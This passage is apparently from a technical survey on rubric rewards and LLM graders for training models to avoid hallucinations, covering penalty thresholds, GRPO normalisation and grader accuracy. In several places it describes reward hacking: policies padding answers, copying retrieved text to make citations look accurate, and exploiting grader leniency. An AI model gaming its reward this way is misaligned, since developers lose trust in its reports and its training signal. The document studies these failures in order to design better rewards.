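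Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score by 2.3 points, but the pitfall criteria made no difference to it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is partly because a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

### Can a rubric list the ways of being wrong?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. A rubric can list the facts, names, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way the answer could mislead, wander off the point or be subtly false. Rubric writers therefore put most of the weight on required content, so a policy can raise its score by adding more material and lose little if some of it is wrong.

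To measure the imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria, researchers took the rubrics for 500 questions from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. A model sorted the 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the remainder unclassified. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

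These shares are only a rough guide to how well a rubric penalises false statements. "Gives the date of the landing as 20 July 1969" counts as presence-based, yet an answer with the wrong date still loses those points. The absence-based share also includes bans that have nothing to do with truth. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, have more than twice RubricHub's share of prohibitions. The questions differ too, but the gap suggests that RubricHub's 8.6% partly reflects how models write rubrics and is not a fixed limit.

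The argument is also weaker for wrong details than for fabrications. Because the landing has only one correct date, the criterion "Gives a date for the landing other than 20 July 1969" covers every wrong one. Unlike a criterion that requires the correct date, it doesn't penalise an answer that gives no date. A writer with a reliable reference answer could write a similar criterion for every date, name and number in it, and LexAgentHallu's checklists do something close to this for law. These criteria would still miss errors in details that the reference answer doesn't mention, such as the launch date if the rubric covers only the landing.

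An invented event has no correct value to compare it with. Someone writing a rubric for Apollo 11 would not think to prohibit an invented telephone call from Collins to an old teacher, and a rubric that did would miss an invented letter to the same teacher. The criterion "Mentions any event not in the reference answer" would catch both, but it would also penalise every true event that the reference leaves out. The writer therefore has to choose between prohibiting specific fabrications, which is easy to grade but never complete, and prohibiting fabrication in general, which covers every case but depends on what the grader can detect.

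### Writing prohibitions from observed faults

One reply to Mahmoud and colleagues is that nobody has to foresee the faults. The policy writes answers throughout training, so a model can read them, find the faults that actually occur and add prohibitions against those. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu, a model with eight billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long answer with citations. Their method, which they call evolving rubrics, works as follows:

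1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout.
2. During training, the policy writes several answers to the question, running its own searches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all these answers together with the material that the policy retrieved and the current rubric. It then writes new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or relevant knowledge that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones penalise undesirable behaviour that it sees in the answers.
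4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted marks form the main part of the reward.
5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers received the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Shao and colleagues' example of a negative criterion penalises copying. A policy can make its citations look accurate by pasting in retrieved text word for word, and the criterion can be written after this happens. The same procedure could penalise the second moonwalk. If some answers describe one and others don't, GPT-4.1 can compare them, check the retrieved pages and add "Says that there was more than one moonwalk" as a negative criterion. This is specific enough for the smaller model to apply, even though no one thought of it in advance.

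The last step favours some faults over others. For marks of 0 and 1, the standard deviation depends only on how many answers contain the fault. In a group of 16 answers it would be:

| Answers that contain the fault | Standard deviation of the marks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 |

A mistake in half of the answers ranks at the top, while a mistake in only one answer ranks near the bottom and may be dropped. A mistake in every answer is also dropped, but GRPO could not have learned from it anyway. The method therefore works well for recurring errors, such as a common wrong date, but less well for invented facts, which vary from answer to answer. If eight of the 16 answers each invent a different telephone call, the rubric needs eight targeted prohibitions, each with a standard deviation of 0.24. One general prohibition would cover all eight calls with a standard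 deviation of 0.50, provided that the grader recognised them as inventions.

Each criterion is also temporary and applies to only one question. Once no answer describes a second moonwalk, all answers get the same mark on that criterion, and the program deletes it. If the error comes back, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. A criterion against describing a second Apollo 11 moonwalk also doesn't directly affect answers to a question about Apollo 12. Any wider benefit depends on the policy learning a general habit from many specific corrections. Shao and colleagues found that removing the added criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points, but that score measures overall quality rather than the number of false statements.

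*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) proposes a related method called OnlineRubrics. A model compares an answer from the current policy with one from a reference policy and writes criteria for the differences that matter. These criteria are added to the existing rubric for grading. The comparison can expose a habit that the policy has picked up in training, since the reference policy is less likely to share it.

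Shao and colleagues point out that methods of this kind write their criteria without looking anything up. For false statements, this is the important difference from DR Tulu, whose rubric writer can consult retrieved pages. Suppose one answer dates the landing to 20 July and the other to 24 July. At least one date is wrong, but the model has to decide which from memory, and if it chooses badly, the new criterion will reward the error. If both answers give 24 July, comparing them won't reveal the error. DR Tulu's rubric writer can settle either case if the retrieved pages contain the date, but it may still miss an invented fact that the pages don't mention.

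Shao and colleagues also describe *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which goes further by training a second model, called a critic, to pick out a fact that is probably wrong. That fact then serves as a criterion. This suits invented facts that differ from answer to answer, because the critic can pick out the telephone call in one answer and the letter in the next. The critic may be wrong, however, so a separate check is still needed to establish whether Collins made the call.

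## How large a penalty must be to change what a model says

Even if a criterion covers a false statement and the grader notices it, the deduction may be too small to change the policy. When a policy has low confidence in a date, it can state the date or leave it out. Training favours whichever choice gets more reward on average, so the rubric's weights determine how reliable a claim must be before stating it raises the average reward.

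### The break-even point

Suppose that a right claim earns $a$ points, a wrong one costs $b$, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the claim is right with probability $p$, stating it earns $pa-(1-p)b$ on average. This is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In the Apollo rubric, the right landing date earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 3, so guessing raises the average score when the chance of being right is above 3/8. A policy with a 40% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, although most of its guesses are wrong. Without the deduction, any chance of being right would make guessing worthwhile. To make guessing unprofitable below 75%, the deduction would have to be 15 points. For 90%, it would have to be 45, more than twice the rubric's current total weight.

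Trial and error in training reinforces the kinds of claim that tend to raise the reward, so the policy does not have to calculate these odds.

Under the Apollo rubric, details that the rubric does not ask for, such as the launch date or an extra event like a telephone call by Collins, earn nothing even when correct, so $a$ is zero and the threshold is 1. If there is any chance of error, it is better to leave the detail out, however small the penalty. A small penalty is therefore enough in principle to discourage invented details that the rubric does not ask for, but it also discourages true ones unless another criterion rewards detail.

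### When the grader makes mistakes

If the grader notices only a share $d$ of wrong claims, the average cost of a wrong claim falls from $b$ to $db$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{db}{a+db}$$

If the grader catches only half of the wrong landing dates, the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.23. Doubling the deduction to 6 points would restore it.

This assumes that a wrong claim earns nothing when the grader misses it, which is reasonable if the criterion states the correct date. If the criterion says only "Gives the correct launch date", a grader that misses the error also awards the points for a right answer. Suppose a right date earns 5 points, a wrong one loses 3, and the grader catches half of the errors. A date that is certainly wrong then earns 1 point on average. Unless the grader catches more than 5/8 of wrong dates, guessing raises the expected score however unsure the model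 is.

The grader may also penalise true claims. If a true claim still earns its $a$ points but draws the deduction with probability $f$, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{db}{a+(d-f)b}$$

With $d$ at one half and $f$ at 0.1, the threshold for the landing date rises only from 0.23 to 0.24. False alarms matter more for minor details. If a true claim is worth 1 point and the grader wrongly applies a 5-point penalty a fifth of the time, stating the claim earns nothing on average, even if the policy is certain of it. This limits how far a developer can raise the penalty to make up for inventions the grader misses, especially under a support standard, which marks obscure true claims as failures.

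*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, a grader's mistakes multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of its two error rates. That factor is the difference $d-f$, or 0.4 in the example. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this in mathematics by deliberately accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones. Training with corrected rewards worked nearly as well as training with error-free ones.

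Those artificial mistakes were spread across answers at random. But a grader that has learned the same false information about an event as the policy will miss the error every time, so $d$ is zero for that error and no penalty is large enough to change the policy's answer.

### Telling the model the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, applies the same calculation to benchmarks. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best choice. The paper proposes adding a confidence target $t$ to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. With these values, the break-even point is exactly $t$. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives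 3.)

Unlike a published rule of this kind, a training rubric is usually hidden from the policy. If a wrong date loses 3 points under one rubric and 15 under another, a policy that sees only the questions cannot adjust to each and has to learn a compromise. The paper similarly argues that if an evaluation doesn't state the threshold, only a model that is always right is best for every penalty.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version, tests four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, the score for never answering.

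Smaller models responded less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. The models could abstain, but they did not compare the odds with the penalty. Similarly, a model that says "I don't know" more often after training may not have learned when to say it.

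Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a fixed threshold by having the model state its confidence $c$, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one:

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.99 | −0.81 |
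| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | +0.36 | −0.04 |

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. This solves the problem of hedged dates, at least where the hedge is a number. Hedging makes the penalty for an error small but also lowers the reward for a true claim, so a policy can't gain by putting "possibly" in front of every date. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. On short factual questions, its stated confidence was about as accurate as that of much larger models, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

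### Four forms of penalty

Penalties can take forms other than a fixed deduction, and the form determines whether the break-even point stays the same throughout an answer or changes with what the answer already contains. The table gives the condition under which adding one more claim raises the expected score, assuming a perfect grader. $S$ is the number of points the answer has already earned.

| Form | Adding a claim pays if $p$ exceeds | Effect |
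|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | $b/(a+b)$ | Same threshold for every claim |
| Subtraction with a floor at zero | $m/(a+m)$, where $m$ is the smaller of $b$ and $S$ | Weak answers can guess cheaply |
| Gate that cancels the reward | $S/(a+S)$ | Strong answers have more to lose |
| Averaging over claims | The answer's current factual precision | Uncertain claims lower the average |

**Subtraction** is the simplest form of penalty to control, since the ratio of $b$ to $a$ sets the threshold. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts the same small amount $\epsilon$ for every claim and adds 1 point for each correct one. A right claim earns $1-\epsilon$ and a wrong one loses $\epsilon$, so stating a claim raises the expected score when its chance of being right exceeds $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.75 would put the threshold at 75%. However, subtraction lets a response offset any number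 of invented claims with enough correct ones.

**A floor at zero** removes the penalty for the worst answers. If an Apollo answer has earned no points, a wrong landing date doesn't lower its score, while a right one still adds 5 points, so the model can only gain by guessing. This does little harm in a test such as the historians' benchmark, but as a training reward it would encourage guessing on the hardest questions.

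**A gate** instead withholds the entire reward if an answer contains one false claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a gate as the only reward, giving an answer 0 if the grader finds any contradiction with retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. They argue that withholding partial credit makes it harder to hack the reward through changes of style. It also prevents correct content from making up for an invented fact.

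But a gate favours short answers. If each claim is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that an answer has no errors falls quickly with its length:

| Number of claims | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 25 | 60% |
| 50 | 36% |

Real errors cluster in some answers, as Wang and colleagues' results for MiMo suggested, so the expected reward usually falls less steeply as claims are added. Still, under a gate that gives a reward of 1 to any answer without errors, adding a claim can never raise the expected reward and usually lowers it.

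Rewarding content as well gives the model a reason to add claims. If only error-free answers earn points, at 1 point per claim, adding a claim to an answer that already has $S$ claims raises the expected reward as long as the new claim's reliability exceeds $S/(S+1)$. The expected reward peaks at 9 or 10 claims when each is 90% reliable, and at about 50 when each is 98% reliable, although nearly two-thirds of those 50-claim answers would contain an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead protect content indirectly. They add a training term that penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, and they stop training if any benchmark of general ability drops by more than 10%.

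**Averaging** rewards factual precision. Adding a claim that is 90% reliable helps an answer whose precision is 80% but harms one whose precision is 95%. The policy can reach a perfect score with a single safe claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a reward for precision alone taught a model to write shorter, less detailed answers. Their alternative is

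$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,q$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number of correct ones. The value of $q$ is 1 if a grader prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, while $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The 1 added to $T$ already makes very short answers less attractive: one correct claim out of one scores 0.50 on the first term, while ten out of ten score 0.91. The logarithm pays for further correct claims, but by less each time.

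The last term is there because answers padded with true facts would otherwise score well, since a penalty for falsehood doesn't affect them. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

### What GRPO does to a penalty

The thresholds so far describe the average reward, but GRPO trains on each answer's advantage. It computes the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and both steps can weaken a penalty.

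Subtracting the group's average reward cancels any penalty that all the answers share, however large, such as a deduction for inventing a second moonwalk. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a variant called DAPO that discards groups in which all rewards are equal. Discarding them doesn't help when every answer invents the same fact, because the policy still has no truthful answer to learn from.

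One truthful answer is enough to restore the signal. Suppose that three of four answers contain the moonwalk and score 0.75, while the fourth scores 1.00. The average is 0.81, so training makes only the fourth answer more likely. The next step, dividing by the standard deviation, removes the size of the penalty:

| Answers | Reward | Advantage | Reward with a doubled penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
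| Three with the invention | 0.75 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| One without it | 1.00 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.73 |

Doubling the penalty doubles both the gap between the answers and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. When a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers receive each, so a deduction of 1 point would have the same effect as one of 50. In a group of 16, an invented fact that appears in one answer gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, while one that appears in eight answers gives each of them −1.

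The size does matter if the answers also differ in other ways. The four Apollo answers from the earlier example show this when the deduction for an invented event rises from 5 to 10 points and the other weights stay the same:

| Answer | Advantage with −5 | Advantage with −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | +1.37 | +1.33 |
| Complete, but invents a second moonwalk | −0.34 | −1.20 |
| Correct, but omits the lunar samples | +0.34 | +0.57 |
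| Complete, but dates the landing to 24 July | −1.37 | −0.69 |

The larger penalty discourages the moonwalk claim more strongly, but it also halves the pressure against the wrong date, even though the deduction for the date hasn't changed. A developer who raises one penalty therefore weakens the effect of the others.

This rescaling helps explain an early failure to train models on stated confidence targets. Wu, Liu and colleagues sampled a different target for each training question, put it in the prompt and applied the corresponding penalty under GRPO. The model abstained at about the same rate whatever the target, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

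*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure largely to the division. Each answer could be right, wrong or an abstention, and few groups contained all three. In groups with only two of these outcomes, GRPO removed the effect of the penalty's size, which was the only part of the reward that varied with the confidence target. For example, if some answers abstained and the rest were wrong, training discouraged the wrong ones equally at targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

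Removing the division but still subtracting the average restored the difference. But it also meant that a few groups with high targets could dominate training, because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ reaches 99 at a target of 0.99. He et al. therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by a factor that is smaller for higher targets, which doesn't change the break-even point. They phase the factor in gradually, because applying it in full from the start made the model almost insensitive to the target again.

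With these changes, a four-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model abstained at almost the same rate for every target.

The method worked worst on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, even the 30-billion-parameter model fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the targets. The targets averaged 45%, so a model that was always wrong would have fallen 45 points short. A correctly scaled penalty can train a policy to act on its uncertainty, but this helps little if that uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate which facts are doubtful.

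Most rubrics produce more than three possible rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, rarely cancels a penalty completely. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the division does cancel its scale. Chen, Asai and colleagues train on such a reward with standard GRPO, so giving an error-free answer 100 instead of 1 would leave every advantage unchanged. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose reward varies continuously, use Dr. GRPO, a version without the division.

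### Penalising the false words

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so even a penalty of the right size affects the whole answer. One invented fact can count against 49 true claims. Some newer methods use the grader's verdicts on individual claims to apply the penalty to the words that state the false ones.

*BALTO* (2026) penalises only the tokens that make a claim false, in answers based on a supplied document. A grader checks each claim against the document. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" receives the penalty. The other words in that claim are neutral, and words in correct claims receive credit.

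Penalising only the wrong words suits wrong details better than fabrications. In "the landing was on 24 July 1969", only the day is wrong. But if the model invents a phone call from Collins to his old teacher, no single word is at fault, so the penalty has to cover the whole claim. A penalty on "teacher" alone might only teach the policy to invent a call to someone else.

*FARCA* (2026) combines the two levels by starting from the advantage of the whole answer and adjusting it for each passage that states a fact, according to the verdict on that fact and the verdict's reliability. For 10.7% of these passages, the adjustment reversed the direction of training, so a true statement in a poor answer could become more likely and a false one in a good answer less likely. For most of the others, the whole-answer advantage already had the same direction, though the adjustment often changed its size.

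A comparison outside reinforcement learning suggests that labelling individual words rather than whole texts is itself helpful. Sina's *南加州大学新突破* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes University of Southern California research on a method called TOPL. The researchers took texts with inserted errors, such as wrong dates and places, and trained models to label each word as reliable or not. They then used these models to write summaries. Across 11 collections of documents, the summaries were more accurate than those from an otherwise identical method that gave each text a single label, and they were not noticeably shorter.

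Penalising particular words can also overcome cancellation. If a method penalises each false claim directly, without subtracting the group's average, an invention that appears in all 16 answers is still penalised. But the method then depends more on the grader, which has to find the false claim and locate the words that make it false. If the grader mistakes a true statement for a false one, the method penalises that statement directly.

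## What a grader can detect from its own knowledge

A penalty for invented events works only if the grader recognises them, and many developers leave this to a language model that cannot search. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a general criterion that "every claim is correct and supported, with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as factual or hallucinated, and trained models on 45,000 pairs of answers ordered by those labels. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models on the main test, so any invention it accepts would be missed in both training and testing.

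Without search, a grader can compare a statement only with what it learned in training. That should be enough to reject the second moonwalk, but the grader can judge only whether Collins's telephone call to an old teacher sounds plausible. A reference answer gives the grader more to compare with, but only on the points the answer covers.

### Agreement with stronger models

To choose a grader for training, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidates on 40 answers to medical questions. Each candidate judged whether each answer met its rubric criteria and whether each statement in it, roughly a sentence long, was factually correct. The reference was the majority verdict of a panel of three leading 2026 models: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the correlation between each candidate's verdicts and the panel's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

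| Grader | Is the criterion met? | Is the statement correct? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.591 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.579 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 | 0.703 |

These correlations do not measure the share of errors caught. If the grader and the panel each call 10% of statements false, a correlation of 0.703 means that the grader flags about seven of every ten statements the panel flags, and a correlation of 0.350 means that it flags about four.

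The two gpt-oss models apply criteria almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they recognise false statements. A developer who chooses a grader by its overall agreement on rubrics could therefore end up with one that applies a general prohibition poorly. Size is no guide either, since the best of the five models has far fewer parameters than two of the others.

The panel also consists of language models, so the correlations measure agreement with stronger models, not with the facts. If all three accept a plausible invention, a grader that accepts it too counts as correct. Adding votes does not help much when the voters make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that taking five votes instead of one from the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A panel of models from three companies should share fewer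 errors, but the models have probably learned from many of the same texts.

### What graders credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how a grader's mistakes affect training. They compared a weak and a strong grader with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of marks in medicine and 75.8% in science. The strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, matched it on 92.1% in both fields.

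During training, they checked the policy every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

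Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority rejected in only 10.3% of its marks in medicine. This figure covers all marks, while the other measure covers only new credits, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast shows why a test on ordinary answers can make a grader look safer than it is, because training reinforces whatever earns points, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes.

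Models also sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by type. The examples in this table apply their categories to Apollo 11:

| What the grader accepted | Share | Example of a wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| One part of a requirement that has several | 33% | The criterion asks for the date and place of the landing, and the answer gives only the place |
| The right topic instead of the exact claim | 21% | The criterion asks for 20 July 1969, and the answer discusses the landing date but gives 24 July |
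| Something the answer only implied | 18% | The criterion asks where Collins was during the landing, and the answer says only that the other two landed |
| A claim without its required explanation | 17% | The answer gives two dates for the moonwalk but does not mention time zones |
| A related but different thing | 8% | The answer gives the launch date instead of the landing date |
| Too few items | 3% | The answer names two of the three astronauts |

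For dates, the most harmful errors are accepting an answer that is merely on the right topic or mentions a related thing, because both can give credit to a wrong date. Accepting an answer that meets only part of a requirement matters when one criterion combines several details. Giving each date its own criterion avoids this, but the grader still has to compare the exact day.

*FACTWASH* (2026) reports similar leniency in a test of AI memory systems, which sometimes rewrite hearsay as fact. A grader that had both the source and the rewritten version missed 14 of 20 misleading rewrites, often explaining that the "core fact" had survived. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but did not remove it. A wrong day in an otherwise accurate account of the landing also leaves the core fact intact.

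In most of the errors in the table, the grader missed that the answer did not say what the criterion required. A more careful grader could notice this without knowing anything about spaceflight. Recognising an invented telephone call requires knowledge that the panel may also lack, and if the panel accepts the call, the study does not count a grader's acceptance of it as an error. The low error rates for gpt-oss-120b are therefore better evidence that it reads carefully than that it detects invented facts.

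The panel is also a limited standard because its members only partly agree with human experts. On about 3,200 marks each in medicine and science, they scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts. The strong grader scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. All these marks were on criteria with positive weights, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the models applies deductions.

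### Tests with known errors

When the errors in a text are already labelled, researchers can measure detection without a panel. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same graders with and without the material that an answer was supposed to follow. One test used 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but was barely more accurate without the documents.

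Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false items the grader flags and the share of correct items it does not flag. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives $d-f$, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Without the documents, $d-f$ was at most 0.17, so a reward of 0 or 1 that depended on the grader's verdicts would keep at most about a sixth of its training signal.

This test is harder than checking well-known history. A claim counts as an error if its document doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, and a grader that cannot see the document cannot tell whether it supports the claim. The results therefore apply more to obscure events, which a grader also has no information about, than to well-known facts such as the date of the Moon landing.

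Newer graders scored much higher in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026). On a yes-or-no criterion for hallucination, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100, GPT 5.6 scored 87.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.9. But Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model with eight billion parameters, scored 88.7 before special training and 99.6 after it. A model that small would be unlikely to beat GPT 5.6 if the test mainly measured factual knowledge. It may have learned what the false answers in this collection look like, or how the labels separate hallucinations from acceptable answers. Neither would necessarily help it detect facts invented by another policy.

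Graders can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that they are often better at confirming right answers than at spotting wrong ones. Answering the question first helps a grader use what it knows, but if its own answer is wrong, it may reject a right one. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the grader flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. They suspect that the grader used the question to form its own answer and then compared the given answer with it, although the wording of the two prompts also differed.

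Kumar and colleagues gave the grader a list of faults to look for, whereas most rubric criteria have the grader check for something desirable. This difference in instructions may partly explain the contrast with the over-generous graders in rubric training. Developers should therefore measure both missed errors and false alarms with the exact wording they will use in training.

### What a reference answer adds

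A reference answer helps most when only one answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a grader the correct answers to factual questions, and its marks matched a human annotator's in 98% to 100% of the sampled cases, depending on the type of question. Kumar and colleagues compared such questions with news summaries, for which many different texts are acceptable. The table gives $d-f$ for Gemini 2.5 Flash, calculated from their results:

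| What the grader had besides the text | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or source | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| A reference answer or summary | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| The source material | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Part of the gain on the factual questions is easy to achieve, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On the summaries, a reference summary did not help by itself, and adding one to the source article removed much of the article's benefit. The grader flagged 31% of correct sentences with the article alone and 70% with both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it treated true sentences as errors when the reference did not include them.

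A long historical answer combines both situations. A reference can give the date of the landing, but it cannot list every true event of the mission, so it would not help a grader tell Collins's invented call from a real school assembly. A reference also does not guarantee that the score reflects how much of an answer is false. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers planted increasing amounts of false content in open-ended answers, and scores from graders with a reference generally tracked the increase less closely than scores from the other automatic methods.

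The grader also has to follow the reference when its own memory disagrees. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 graders to mark by the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points with plausible replacements, depending on the dataset, and by 27 to 49 points with random ones. GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points in any of these tests, so this weakness depends heavily on the model generation.

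The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. This would matter in training when the rubric is right and the grader's own knowledge is wrong or out of date. For example, a rubric could accept October for the eruption that buried Pompeii, but a grader relying on the traditional August date might still deduct points. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

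### Comparing dates

Direct tests of graders on wrong dates planted in long answers are lacking. The closest evidence comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which tested whether graders notice that a document was out of date. It used internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Each question asked which document applied on a given date. An answer citing the old standard was right if that date fell before the standard was replaced and wrong if it fell after.

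The graders were given the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but not the statement that one replaced the other. They accepted nearly all the answers that were right for the earlier date. In an earlier pilot, an open 32-billion-parameter model had flagged almost every old document whatever the date. In a test with only wrong answers, this would look like near-perfect detection.

The researchers then added a line from an incomplete register, which listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 wrong answers each grader caught:

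| Grader | Documents only | With the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The better graders could compare dates well when given both, but they often relied on the register over the documents. Detection also fell when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Warning the graders that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the first three models, but false alarms also returned.

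A reference answer in a rubric could have the same effect if the grader treats it as complete. Suppose the reference omits the launch date and the answer gives 14 July instead of 16 July. Even if the grader could recall the right date, it may accept the wrong one because nothing in the reference contradicts it. The developer should therefore state in the grading prompt that the reference is incomplete, and check whether this makes the grader reject more true details.

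### Confident prose

When a grader cannot settle a claim from memory or a reference, the writing style can affect its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which graders preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and marked down expressions of uncertainty, although human readers did not. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them.

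*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) isolates the effect of tone by comparing hedged and confident job-interview answers with the same technical content. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated none of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding, but it praised five of the confident ones for exceptional competency or deep understanding. Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five graders chose formatted text over plain text with identical content 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators did so 57% of the time on average.

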